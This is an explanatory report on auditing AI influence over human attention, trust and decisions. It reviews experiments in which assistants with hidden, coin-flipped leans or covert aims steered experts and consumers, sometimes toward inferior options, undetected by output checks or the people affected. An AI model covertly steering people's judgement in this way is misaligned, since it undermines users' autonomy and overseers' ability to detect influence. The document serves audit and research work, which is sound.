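# Detecting AI influence on human attention, trust and judgement that output monitoring misses

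## What output monitoring records and why it can miss influence on people

Banks, hospitals, employers and public offices use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to draft documents, sort applications, flag suspicious payments and recommend what to do next. Often a person makes the final decision, and the organisation records it. Regulators, customers and managers want evidence that such an arrangement works as its operator says. Assurance is the work of gathering and presenting that evidence so that others can rely on the operator's claims.

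Much of that evidence comes from output monitoring, which means checking an AI system's outputs, and the decisions recorded after them, against rules or quality standards. A reviewer might sample a hundred loan recommendations and count the errors, or confirm that a qualified employee signed off on each one. This catches faults in the output, such as a wrong figure or an insult. It can miss influence, meaning how an AI system changes what a person attends to, believes, trusts or decides, compared with what would have happened otherwise.

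Suppose an AI assistant recommends that an accounts clerk release a payment the bank has held. The clerk finds the recommendation sensible and clicks "approve". The payment system records the clerk's name, the time and the approval, so anyone who reads the log later sees a human decision. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, writes in *Awareness Training Won't Protect Employees from Their Own AI Tools* that this is normal in most companies. He says the application logs a legitimate human action, and the company rarely links that action to the AI conversation, if it keeps the conversation at all. He adds that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, now includes this pattern in its list for AI agents.

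Zeltser proposes letting investigators see what the AI suggested as well as what the employee did. This is worth doing, but a log of the recommendation and the approval still wouldn't show whether the clerk looked at the invoice or would have released the payment without the recommendation.

### Attention, trust, reliance and judgement

The click comes at the end of a longer process, which can be described with four terms. Attention is what a person looks at and thinks about, and for how long. Trust is a person's attitude that the system will serve their purpose. Judgement is how a person weighs what they have noticed to reach a conclusion. Reliance is acting on the system's output.

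In the accounts department, attention determines whether the clerk opens the invoice or reads only the assistant's summary. Trust is the clerk's belief that the assistant would have caught a fake. Judgement is how the clerk weighs the supplier's good history against an unfamiliar bank account number. Reliance is the clerk's click to approve the payment, the only one of the four that the payment log records.

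People often use "trust" and "reliance" interchangeably, but an auditor needs to separate them because reliance can be observed, while trust has to be inferred or asked about. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and explain how the two can diverge. A person may have to rely on a system they distrust, or may trust one highly because it tends to agree with them, without ever having assessed its advice. Twenty of the experiments collected subjective ratings, such as trust or confidence, alongside measures of behaviour. Raees and Papangelis conclude that such ratings do not necessarily reveal whether people rely on AI appropriately.

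Over-reliance means following AI advice when the person would have done better without it. Many experiments use a simpler rule and count every acceptance of wrong advice. Suppose someone starts with the wrong answer, the AI gives the same wrong answer, and the person keeps it. Under the older scoring method, which Raees and Papangelis found in 10 of their 22 studies, this counts as over-reliance, although the AI did not change the answer. A newer method, also used in 10 studies, leaves such cases out. The methods differ on whether over-reliance is defined by the final answer or by the difference the AI made. If it is defined by the difference the AI made, checking final answers cannot measure it.

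### Open persuasion and hidden influence

The word "influence" is neutral. It covers both a colleague pointing out a mistake and a swindler deceiving a victim. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the most useful account of the cases in between.

They distinguish two ways one person can change another's decision, by changing the options or by changing how the other person understands them. The manager of a car dealership who wants her staff to work late in summer might argue that shoppers stay out longer on light evenings, so late shifts mean more commission. If that fails, she might offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion, because she makes her case openly and her staff remain free to refuse. She might also threaten to fire them. That is coercion, which leaves only one acceptable option, but her staff know what is happening and can say afterwards why they complied.

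Susser and colleagues define manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". In one example, you love martinis but shouldn't drink, and your friends tempt you by parading the finest martinis in front of you. You know you are being tempted and can weigh the temptation like anything else. In another, your friends hear that you plan an evening of drinking, which you yourself think unwise. They post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them, and you decide to stay sober. Only the second case is manipulation under this definition, because the influence was hidden, even though it led to a decision you would endorse.

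The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that "hidden" is too hard to define. He asks whether a government that puts graphic health warnings on cigarette packs must also explain the psychology that makes them effective. Susser and colleagues answer that people don't need to know the psychology, as long as their ordinary assumptions about why the warning is there, and roughly how it works, are correct. If the alcohol lobby had paid for the warnings to drive smokers towards drinking, those assumptions would be false and the influence would be hidden.

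Other philosophers hold that manipulation can be open, as in a blatant guilt trip. Susser and colleagues reply that a guilt trip you recognise is either irresistible, which makes it coercion, or a bad reason that you chose to act on. This second reply is weaker because it mostly restates their definition, which gives a reader who thinks guilt trips are manipulative little reason to change their mind.

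The reply to Sunstein also applies well to AI. Suppose an assistant ranks suppliers by the commission they pay, but a clerk believes it ranks them by price. The clerk is under a hidden influence even if every fact on the screen is true. If the clerk knows about the commission, the influence is not hidden, even if they don't understand the ranking formula.

Two features of manipulation make it hard to audit. According to Susser and colleagues, someone must intend to hide the influence, so accidentally hidden influence does not count. The manipulation must also succeed. Saying that a firm manipulated its customers is a claim about the customers' decisions as well as the firm's methods, much as deceiving someone, unlike lying to them, requires that they end up with a false belief. Evidence about the people affected may be "difficult, if not impossible, to access", so Susser and colleagues focus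 instead on manipulative practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. *Online Manipulation* treats exploiting a person's vulnerabilities as a means by which hidden influence works, while their other article of that year, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), defines online manipulation more narrowly by making such exploitation a requirement. Legislatures that restrict manipulation write their own tests.

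An auditor of influence can set aside the question of intent at first, because people can fail to notice influence that nobody has concealed. *First Impressions* (2026) showed participants an AI summary and user reviews of a product, measured how much each source changed their views, and asked them to rank how helpful the sources had been. In about 28% of observations, participants gave the reviews more credit although the AI summary had influenced them more, while they made the opposite mistake in only about 5%. The summary was not hidden, yet asking participants which source had influenced them more would have given an auditor the wrong answer more than a quarter of the time.

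### Harms that no single output contains

Most safety tests of AI models grade one response to one prompt, which can reveal a toxic remark or a factual error. In *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that such tests overlook interaction harms, which develop through repeated use. Examples include becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot and gradually letting it replace one's own thinking.

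Some of these harms are compositional, meaning that each response looks benign but the same pattern repeated across a conversation is worrying. For example, an assistant might kindly tell a lonely user one evening that it enjoys their company. If it says this every evening, and gently gives the user a reason to stay and chat whenever they mention a friend, the user may stop seeing friends, even though a grader would not object to any single message.

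Other behaviours are emergent, meaning they appear only after several turns. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research finding that anthropomorphic behaviour, in which a model expresses selfhood, emotion or a relationship with the user, appears disproportionately later in a conversation. A test that stops after the first response misses these later instances.

In the remaining cases, the harm is an effect on the user, so a grader cannot establish it from the text alone. A grader may find manipulative language in a response but cannot tell from the response whether it changed the user's decision. Nor can a grader tell whether a warm response fostered dependence, or whether racial bias in a recommendation changed whom a manager hired.

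Text that would pass an accuracy check can also influence people more than other text with the same content. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI argued for an assigned ranking of stocks, personalising its advice to the context of some participants but not others. A judge who did not know which version was which confirmed that both covered the stock information equally. The personalised advice still moved participants closer to the AI's ranking and led them to reconsider more often. A fact-check would have missed this effect, and so would a satisfaction survey, because participants' evaluations of the AI showed no detectable change except that they reported feeling more influenced.

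Longer tests, with a real or simulated user who responds as people do, can expose the first two of these gaps, but only data about people can close the third. Ibrahim and colleagues add that fixed test prompts are written as if all users were the same, while models adapt to who seems to be asking. They cite work in which a model's refusals of dangerous requests varied with the user's perceived identity. An auditor who tests with one kind of user may therefore see behaviour that other users never encounter.

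The position paper does not measure how common interaction harms are, but its logical point about effects on the user does not depend on that number. It also describes a way to make these effects easier to test for. Once an experiment with people has linked a particular model behaviour to a particular effect, a simple test for the behaviour can replace the experiment. The test is only as good as that link, which may weaken when the model or its users change.

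A fourth gap in decision records concerns attention, because logs don't show what a person failed to look at. Software writes a log entry when something happens, so not opening the invoice leaves no entry. If an organisation tracks which files its staff open, a missing entry shows that someone didn't open a file, but only for the files it chose to track. An entry also doesn't show whether the person read the file after opening it.

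*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 228 critical care physicians that gives an idea of how much records of AI output can miss. Each physician received four to six written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. For each case, they chose among 14 to 16 treatment plans that combined fluids with drugs to raise blood pressure. One group saw a single treatment recommended by the AI, another saw a few options to consider, and another saw options to avoid. Every physician also decided one case, picked at random, without AI advice.

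With a single recommendation on the screen, physicians chose exactly the AI's plan in 26.8% of decisions, against 8.0% when they worked unaided. A log of "advice followed" and "advice not followed" would capture that increase if the unaided figure were available for comparison. It would miss that physicians who did not follow the AI were still adjusting to it. When the AI's advice was good, the share of physicians choosing a plan one step away from it fell from 48.7% to 21.3%. When the advice was poor, that share rose from 25.5% to 38.8%. The rise alone is not statistically significant (p = 0.09), but the difference between the two patterns is clear.

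The group that saw options to avoid shows the missing entry even better. When the AI warned against good treatments, the share of physicians who chose them dropped from 15.5% to 4.1%. In a hospital, the record of such a case would include the treatment the patient received but not the better one the physician dropped.

Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that the two formats with several options drew physicians' attention away from the patient's case and towards trying to understand the AI. One participant complained of getting "opposing recommendations with similar confidence". The researchers based this suggestion on written comments and did not track what the physicians looked at, so it is only a plausible interpretation.

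### Two offices with the same record

The sepsis experiment relied mainly on a comparison with unaided decisions. An invented example shows why an auditor needs a similar comparison. Two offices each process 100 applications in a month. In both, an AI recommends approval or rejection, a reviewer decides, and the log records 90 agreements and 10 disagreements. Suppose an auditor could rerun the month with the AI switched off, and the reviewers reached the AI's answer on their own in 88 cases in office A and 55 in office B.

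| Per 100 cases | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements in the log | 90 | 90 |
| Agreements without the AI | 88 | 55 |
| Net change in agreement | 2 | 35 |
| Decisions that the AI changed, fewest to most | 2 to 22 | 35 to 55 |

The last row needs explaining because the net change can understate the AI's influence. In office A, 12 decisions would have gone against the AI's recommendation if nobody had seen it. The AI may have switched two of those to match its recommendation and changed nothing else. It may also have switched all 12 and led reviewers to decide against 10 recommendations they would otherwise have matched. The number of matches would still be 90 (88 − 10 + 12), but the AI would have changed 22 decisions, not two. The same arithmetic gives between 35 and 55 changed decisions in office B. The two ranges do not overlap, so the AI changed more decisions in office B whichever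 individual decisions changed, even though the two offices' logs are identical.

The high agreement in office A could have an ordinary explanation. Sivaraman and colleagues note that doctors already have established guidelines for straightforward cases, so the AI's advice has little left to change, whether or not it is accurate. In such cases, the person and the AI agree because they follow the same rules. Raees and Papangelis make the general point that agreement rates cannot separate reliance on the AI from overlap between what the person and the AI would have decided anyway. Eight of the 22 experiments in their review report an agreement rate. Eight report a switch rate, the share of decisions that people change after seeing the advice, which would have distinguished the two offices.

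Calculating a switch rate requires knowing what a person decided before seeing the advice. In 20 of the 22 experiments, people gave an answer first. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states that researchers must compare assisted decisions with uninfluenced human ones, and that they cannot infer reliance when the person's first decision already matches the advice. Most workplaces lack that first decision because the recommendation is already on the screen when the reviewer opens the case. An office could ask reviewers to decide before seeing it, but that would slow the work. It could also change the behaviour being measured, because people who have just committed to an answer may treat advice differently.

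The auditor wants to know the counterfactual, meaning what the same person would have done if the AI had said something else or been absent. Nobody can observe this directly, because a reviewer cannot decide the same case for the first time twice. An auditor can estimate it across many cases by withholding the AI from a random sample of them, or by choosing at random which option the AI favours. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) used the second method with professional analysts.

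Where no comparison is possible, an auditor can still look at how the decision was made. If reviewers in office B approve cases within seconds and never open the application, the 90 agreements look much less like 90 independent judgements. Evidence about the process can show how the influence worked, but it doesn't prove that the decision would otherwise have been different, because a reviewer who skipped the file might have approved the case after studying it for an hour. A comparison measures the size of the influence without showing how it worked. The auditor therefore needs at least one of these kinds of evidence, and both when the stakes are high.

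Two kinds of audit follow from this. A process audit examines the steps by which a person, an AI system or both reached a result. In the accounts department, it would cover which documents the clerk opened, whether the clerk formed a view before the recommendation appeared, and what the assistant retrieved and left out. An interaction audit examines whole exchanges between people and an AI system, and how those exchanges affect the people.

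The second definition builds on a distinction that Ibrahim and colleagues draw between static evaluations, which assess isolated inputs and outputs, and interactive ones, which follow an exchange over many turns or measure its effects on users over time. The distinction does not depend on who carries out the test. An automated test with a realistic simulated user can count as interactive, while a study in which people rate single responses is static. Real chat logs supply large amounts of authentic behaviour, but Ibrahim and colleagues warn that they are a poor basis for conclusions about cause. Reading transcripts is therefore only part of an interaction audit.

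### Good advice ought to change minds

The manager of office B could reply that they bought the AI because it has information the reviewers lack. If it changed 35 decisions, it may have corrected 35 mistakes, and office A is the one wasting its money. An adviser who never changes anyone's mind is useless, and an audit that counted all influence as a defect would give its best score to a system that everyone ignores.

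The objection is sound, and evidence supports it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) examined whether AI advice polarises people by telling them what they want to hear. More flattery weakened the AI's tendency to bring people closer together, but the information in its advice generally outweighed the flattery. The sepsis experiment also supports the objection. Physicians who always followed the AI's single recommendation would have chosen an optimal treatment, as rated by a panel of five specialists, in only 31.8% of decisions, compared with 47.1% for unaided physicians. An output monitor would therefore have flagged the AI as dangerous. Yet physicians who saw the recommendation and then decided for themselves chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time. Their lead over unaided physicians could be due to chance, but there is no sign of the harm that the AI's own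 score would suggest. Output monitoring can therefore also raise false alarms about advice that people handle well.

Influence of the same kind and similar size can also do harm. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked participants to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better than the other. A chatbot raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and cut that share by almost 30 when it promoted the worse one. Presenting the chatbot as a bank's and disclosing the bank's interest did not weaken the effect. An auditor who knew only the size of the effect could not tell whether the chatbot was helping people.

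So an audit has to establish not only that the AI influences people, but also whether they decide better or worse because of it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes one approach, which is to test whether a person and an AI together do better than the person alone. This is a good start, but a single overall score can hide a problem. Suppose that in office B the AI and the unaided reviewers would have differed in 45 cases, and that the AI was right in 30 of them and the reviewers in 15. With the AI switched on, the reviewers went along with it in 28 of the 30 cases and in 7 of the 15. They made 28 corrections and 7 new mistakes, but the overall score would show only a net gain of 21 correct decisions.

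Researchers split such a result into two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often reviewers switch to the AI's answer when they were initially wrong and the AI was right, which here is 28 out of 30 cases, or 93%. Relative self-reliance is how often reviewers keep their own answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong, which here is 8 out of 15 cases, or 53%. Perfect reviewers would score 100% on both. These reviewers gain a lot from the AI, but they also abandon a correct answer nearly half the time when the AI is wrong. If the AI gets worse, they may lose that gain and still keep deferring to it.

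Both rates require a right answer. Many decisions have none that an auditor could look up, such as a choice between two good candidates for a job. In those cases the auditor has to judge the influence by how it works, using the distinction between open persuasion and hidden influence. On a reasonable reading of Susser and colleagues, influence is legitimate when it works through reasons the person can examine and reject, and the person roughly understands where the advice comes from and what it is for. On this reading, influence is illegitimate when it depends on the person not noticing it or being wrong about its purpose.

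Influence can be hidden and still lead to a good decision, as in the case of the friends and their calorie articles, or fairly open and lead to bad ones, as in the case of the chatbot with the disclosed interest. An auditor who reports only how the influence worked, or only the decisions it led to, leaves out something the people concerned would want to know.

Organisations that present human review as a safeguard also need to show that a second person examines each case and would catch the AI's mistakes. At least 35 of Office B's 90 agreements happened only because the AI answered first, so those 35 are not evidence that the AI is accurate, even if all 35 decisions were correct. Office B would therefore be wrong to cite all 90 as proof of accuracy, though it might well do so because experienced reviewers confirmed the AI's answer nine times out of ten.

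## Experiments that randomise what the AI favours

An auditor can tell office A from office B without switching the AI off, by letting chance decide what it recommends. In a decision with two defensible options, X and Y, a virtual coin flip sets which one the AI will argue for with each participant, who doesn't know about the coin flip. Because chance alone forms the two groups, they should be alike on average in skill, experience and everything else. If one group then chooses X more often than the other, by more than chance would explain, the AI's position caused the difference.

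This method also works for decisions that have no correct answer, because it tests only whether people would have chosen differently had the AI favoured the other option. The usual measure is the flip rate, which is the share of people who choose an option when the AI favours it minus the share who choose it when the AI favours the alternative. A flip rate of zero means the AI's position had no net effect, and a rate of 100 percentage points means everyone chose whichever option the AI favoured.

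A flip rate compares people whose AI favoured one position with people whose AI favoured another, not with people working without AI. It therefore misses any effect the AI has on both groups equally. The flip rate could be zero even if the assistant led everyone to skip the raw data, or never mentioned a third option that a person working alone would have found.

### Fifty analysts and a coin

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published one such experiment, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, in October 2026. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 professional analysts who practise causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates how one thing affects another. Each analyst worked for about an hour with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code, on data from an invented farming cooperative.

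The cooperative offers its members an optional advisory service, and about 40% of them have enrolled. Its board wants to know whether to roll the service out to everyone or discontinue it. The service has to raise productivity by about 3% to 4% to be worth keeping, but the board hasn't defined productivity. Each analyst therefore had to make four choices to reach an estimate, each between two reasonable options. *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), an account on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, reports that each choice could change the estimate by several percentage points, enough to move it across the board's threshold.

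For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip set the agent's "lean", the option it would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to treat the lean as its own view, raise it when the analysis reached that choice, and make the best case the data allowed. They also forbade it to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and let it change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted it. A fifth coin flip set its lean on the final recommendation.

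On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's favoured option 86% of the time. A coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, so the figure would be about 50% if the agent had no influence. The table gives the rates 凤凰网 reports for each decision. The last column is calculated from those rates, assuming that the coin split the analysts evenly.

| Decision | The two options | Choices matching the lean | Implied flip rate |
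|---|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% | 84 points |
| How to weight the farms | Every farm equally, or by how much it produces | 90% | 80 points |
| How to compare farms | Changes from before to after enrolment, or levels with statistical adjustment | 82% | 64 points |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms only, or the full membership | 81% | 62 points |

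Of the analysts whose agent favoured option A, 86% chose A. Of those whose agent favoured B, 86% chose B and the other 14% chose A. The flip rate is therefore 86 minus 14, or 72 points. It would be the same if one option were more popular but matches still averaged 86%. For example, if 96% chose A when the agent favoured A, and 76% chose B when it favoured B, the flip rate would be 96 minus 24, or 72 points.

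The flip rate is lower than the match rate because some matches are luck. Suppose 28% of choices would have been the same whatever the agent argued. Half of those, or 14% of all choices, would still match the agent's lean by chance. Adding the 72% that followed the lean gives the 86% match rate. This assumes that nobody chose an option because the agent opposed it. If some analysts did, more than 72% of choices must have depended on the coin, so 72% is the lowest share consistent with the result. The trial's 95% confidence interval for the flip rate is wide, from 60 to 83 points, but well above zero.

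### The final recommendation

The agent's lean on the last question, whether to roll the service out, had a weaker and less certain effect. When the agent favoured a rollout, 54% of analysts recommended one, against 36% when it favoured discontinuing. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 points (p = 0.069), which is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. They also tested whether the lean could push analysts into recommending a policy that their own estimate didn't support. They put this effect at 23 points, with even more uncertainty (p = 0.110).

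The small, doubtful effect of the agent's final advice is not reassuring, because by then the analysts already had an estimate and the board's threshold left them little to decide. The agent had already helped to choose the measure, method, farms and weights behind that estimate. In an exploratory analysis, the leans on those four decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The 82% is a rough figure, since the analysis was not planned in advance and used at most 50 recommendations, but the mechanism is plausible. An auditor who had randomised only the final advice would have missed the much larger effect on the earlier decisions.

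This affects which step of a process an auditor should randomise. Organisations tend to record and review the last decision, because that is the one with consequences. In the trial, the agent had more room to influence the earlier choices, which look technical and which a manager would rarely ask to see. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, makes a similar point about data analysis, which can look sound and have correct code and arithmetic while still depending on judgement calls that its author barely considered.

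### How the agent changed minds

Most of the analysts probably had no view for the agent to change. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that in 77% of decisions, the agent stated its side before the analyst had taken one. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, the tendency of the first number or proposal to pull later judgements towards it. The agent also seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option. Herdağdelen and colleagues attribute the agent's influence to "making the case for only one option".

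Having a view first only partly protected analysts from the agent's influence. In 38 cases, an analyst had stated a preference before the agent gave its own. These analysts switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed. Because people also change their minds for other reasons as they work, the effect is measured as the difference between these rates, which is 53 points after rounding (p < 0.001). The analysts who spoke first may well have been unusual, but the comparison between the two groups is fair because the coin still determined which of them the agent disagreed with.

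One analyst had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. Claude Code built the analysis, then argued for a different option on two of the decisions. The analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation". The analyst may have been persuaded by a good argument or may have wanted to finish. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations, and Herdağdelen and colleagues don't claim that it does. Accepting the recommendation isn't foolish when both options are defensible and the agent will do the work either way.

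The analysts knew they were talking to an AI agent that had a preference, but they presumably thought the preference reflected its reading of the data, when a coin flip had decided it. Under the test that Susser and colleagues apply to health warnings, that mistaken assumption makes the influence hidden. Checking the agent's arguments for falsehoods would not have revealed the influence, because every argument was honest.

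### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, Herdağdelen and colleagues asked the analysts, who couldn't look back at their conversations, why they had chosen each option over the other. In their answers, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. When asked about ownership, 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The analysts recalled most of their choices accurately, so poor memory of the decisions doesn't explain this.

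These figures are weaker evidence of self-deception than the headlines suggest. An analyst who found an argument convincing would repeat it when asked for a reason, and might have named the agent if asked where the idea came from. The result does show that written justifications are a poor way to detect influence. A manager who read these explanations would have found competent reasons written by the analysts, with no sign of where most of those reasons came from.

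Analysts' confidence was no better as a signal of influence. On a scale from 0 (no better than a coin flip) to 100 (would stake their professional reputation on it), analysts who followed all four of the agent's leans averaged 71, while those who departed from at least one averaged 73. Wright (2026) reports in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* that six of the 50 guessed the study was about AI's influence on people, but none suspected that a coin flip had determined the agent's views.

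People did much the same before AI was involved. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated asking prices. The prices shifted both groups' valuations equally. The students admitted that the prices had influenced them, while the estate agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their own professional judgement.

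*AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another article on the same Chinese portal, 凤凰网, reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect on the analysts. With 50 people, the study could have detected only a very large protective effect, so moderate ones are still possible.

### Work done without the agent

Another 11 analysts from the same pool did the task without AI. Reviewers who did not know which analyses had used the agent found serious errors of method or code in 6 of the 11 analyses done without it (55%) and 3 of the 50 done with it (6%). The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 minutes with it.

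If the agent caused the improvement, that is a strong argument for keeping it, whatever its effect on judgement. But the 11 had chosen to work without AI, so the comparison was not randomised. Sorting the same nine flawed analyses at random would produce a gap this wide less than once in a thousand tries, so it is too large to put down to luck. It could still reflect who the 11 were, because people who decline an AI coding agent may have less practice with current tools or differ in some way nobody measured. The finding about leans rests on random assignment, so it is much more secure than the finding about quality.

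Both could be true, in which case an organisation would make fewer errors while basing its decisions on fewer independent judgements.

### How far the result travels

The agent in the trial was told which options to favour, but ordinary assistants have preferences without being told. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran an agent with no assigned lean, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. In normal use, every analyst who asks the same model may therefore get the same advice. If the four match rates in the table were independent, about 55% of analysts would follow a shared set of leans on all four decisions. With no influence and evenly split opinion, 6% would make that combination of choices. An agent with no assigned lean would probably influence analysts less, so the real figure should be lower, but many teams could still agree only because they use the same model. Herdağdelen and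 colleagues warn that "apparent consensus may then reflect the model's priors rather than independent judgment".

The experiment used one task and one model. The client was fictional and the data synthetic, so the recommendation affected nobody. The analysts knew the statistics but not farming. Wright suggests that experienced farmers or board members might have been harder to influence, which is plausible for a question such as whether large farms should count for more. KIberblick adds that just under a third of the analysts had at most two years of professional experience.

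The researchers also registered their analysis plan late, after the first 17 participants had started. Registration stops researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the most striking result once they have seen the data, and registering late weakens that protection. This hardly matters for the 72-point effect, which no reasonable choice of method would produce from nothing, but it matters more for the 17- and 23-point effects, where a small change in the analysis could move the result across the significance threshold.

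Both options were defensible, so the analysts lost little by following the agent. In a trial published in September 2026, people followed an AI's advice even though it favoured a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes the trial, in which Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues had 233 people rate options in everyday decisions, such as buying a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a friend, before and after consulting an AI adviser. For each decision, the researchers designed one option to be best and three to be inferior. Some advisers were neutral, while others had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option.

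The misaligned advisers, which had a hidden aim, shifted preferences towards the inferior option by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and up to 20 in emotional ones. In the financial decisions, 86.8% of participants called one kind of misaligned adviser helpful, and 78.9% said the same of the other. This design shows harm directly, which an experiment can't do if it randomises which of two equally good options the AI favours. However, someone has to decide in advance which option is best.

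### Writing assistants with opinions

Researchers had used opinionated AI to shift people's views before AI agents could run an analysis. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, configured to argue that social media is either good or bad. Independent judges then rated the opinions in the posts, and the writers filled in a survey of their own attitudes.

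Both the participants' posts and their survey answers shifted towards the side the assistant favoured. The shift in the posts is unsurprising, since the assistant wrote some of the words. The survey matters more, because participants answered it themselves with no suggestions on the screen. The model was GPT-3, which is far weaker than the models in common use today.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, with two preregistered experiments and 2,582 participants. People wrote about issues such as standardised testing and the death penalty with biased autocomplete suggestions, and their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. Most did not notice the bias or its effect on them. The researchers also showed some participants similar content as fixed text, which moved them less, so reading the arguments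 doesn't explain the whole effect. Something about writing with the suggestions seems to add to it.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues then warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift in attitudes. This suggests that a notice on the screen may not solve the problem, and other experiments had similar results. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, reports a survey experiment with more than 1,500 Americans. Labelling policy messages as written by an AI or by a human expert did not change how persuasive they were, although most participants believed the labels. In the index fund experiment, disclosing the bank's interest did not reduce the effect of its chatbot's advice either.

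Warning people that the author is biased fails, though one could expect it to work better than a label that only names the author. Perhaps this is because the warning comes without instructions. A writer who learns that an assistant is biased still doesn't know which of their ideas came from it, or how much to correct for it. None of these experiments tested warnings on professionals making technical choices, who have more practice at discounting advice from interested parties.

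### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot that argued against their position on a particular economic policy whenever the policy came up, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

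The 21 points fit other evidence that models persuade well when they argue openly. In two survey experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*). PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* describes US trials in which a conversation of about six minutes moved support for a presidential candidate by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale, even among committed partisans. The 4-point and 21-point results don't conflict, because the scales differ and a voter's choice of president is probably harder to shift than an opinion on an economic policy.

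The 1 point is harder to explain. The open conversation changed people's views on the same policy, so fixed opinions can't be the reason. The two conditions differed in more than secrecy. The open conversation was about the policy throughout, while the covert argument appeared only when the policy came up as people used the chatbot for their own purposes, which may have happened very little in eight weeks. The experiments with labels and disclosure also suggest that knowing where a message comes from changes its effect only slightly. The covert argument therefore seems more likely to have failed because users saw little of it, and only in passing, than because it was covert. A cleaner test would compare two equally long and equally focused conversations and reveal the purpose in only one.

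The analysts had to make a choice, and just as it came up the agent recommended an option and was ready to write the code for it. A person can accept a recommendation like that without believing anything new. An opinion survey some time later would pick up the influence only if the person had changed their mind and not changed it back. Nobody asked the analysts weeks later how they would weight farms in a new analysis, and it is quite possible that their answers would have shown little effect of the coin flip that decided which option the agent favoured.

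Prior opinion must also matter, though less than expected. The people in the political experiment already held a position that the chatbot argued against, while most analysts saw the agent's view before forming their own. But analysts who had already taken a side still gave it up in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed. People are less attached to a statistical method than to a political conviction, and no one else present shares the analyst's preference.

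An auditor should therefore be cautious about applying an estimate from one setting to another. On the evidence so far, people seem most easily influenced when they hand over a piece of work, have no settled view about how to do it and get the AI's preference as they are choosing. Much of what AI agents now do in offices fits this description. A chatbot that occasionally inserts a political remark seems to have much less influence, at least over eight weeks and on one policy.

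### How many decisions an audit needs

The size of the effect decides whether an organisation can run such a trial on itself. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. For choices near 50%, the number of independent decisions needed in each arm is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ d² = 3.92 ÷ d²

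where d is the flip rate as a fraction, so that 10 points is 0.1. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The two factors of 0.5 are the shares choosing each option, and the 2 is there because chance affects both arms. Since d is squared, an effect one tenth the size needs a hundred times as many decisions. The last column of the table applies this to an office with 100 suitable cases a month, like offices A and B.

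| Flip rate to detect | Decisions per arm | Both arms | Time at 100 cases a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 25 | 50 | 2 weeks |
| 20 points | 98 | 196 | 2 months |
| 10 points | 392 | 784 | 8 months |
| 5 points | 1,568 | 3,136 | 2.6 years |
| 1 point | 39,200 | 78,400 | 65 years |

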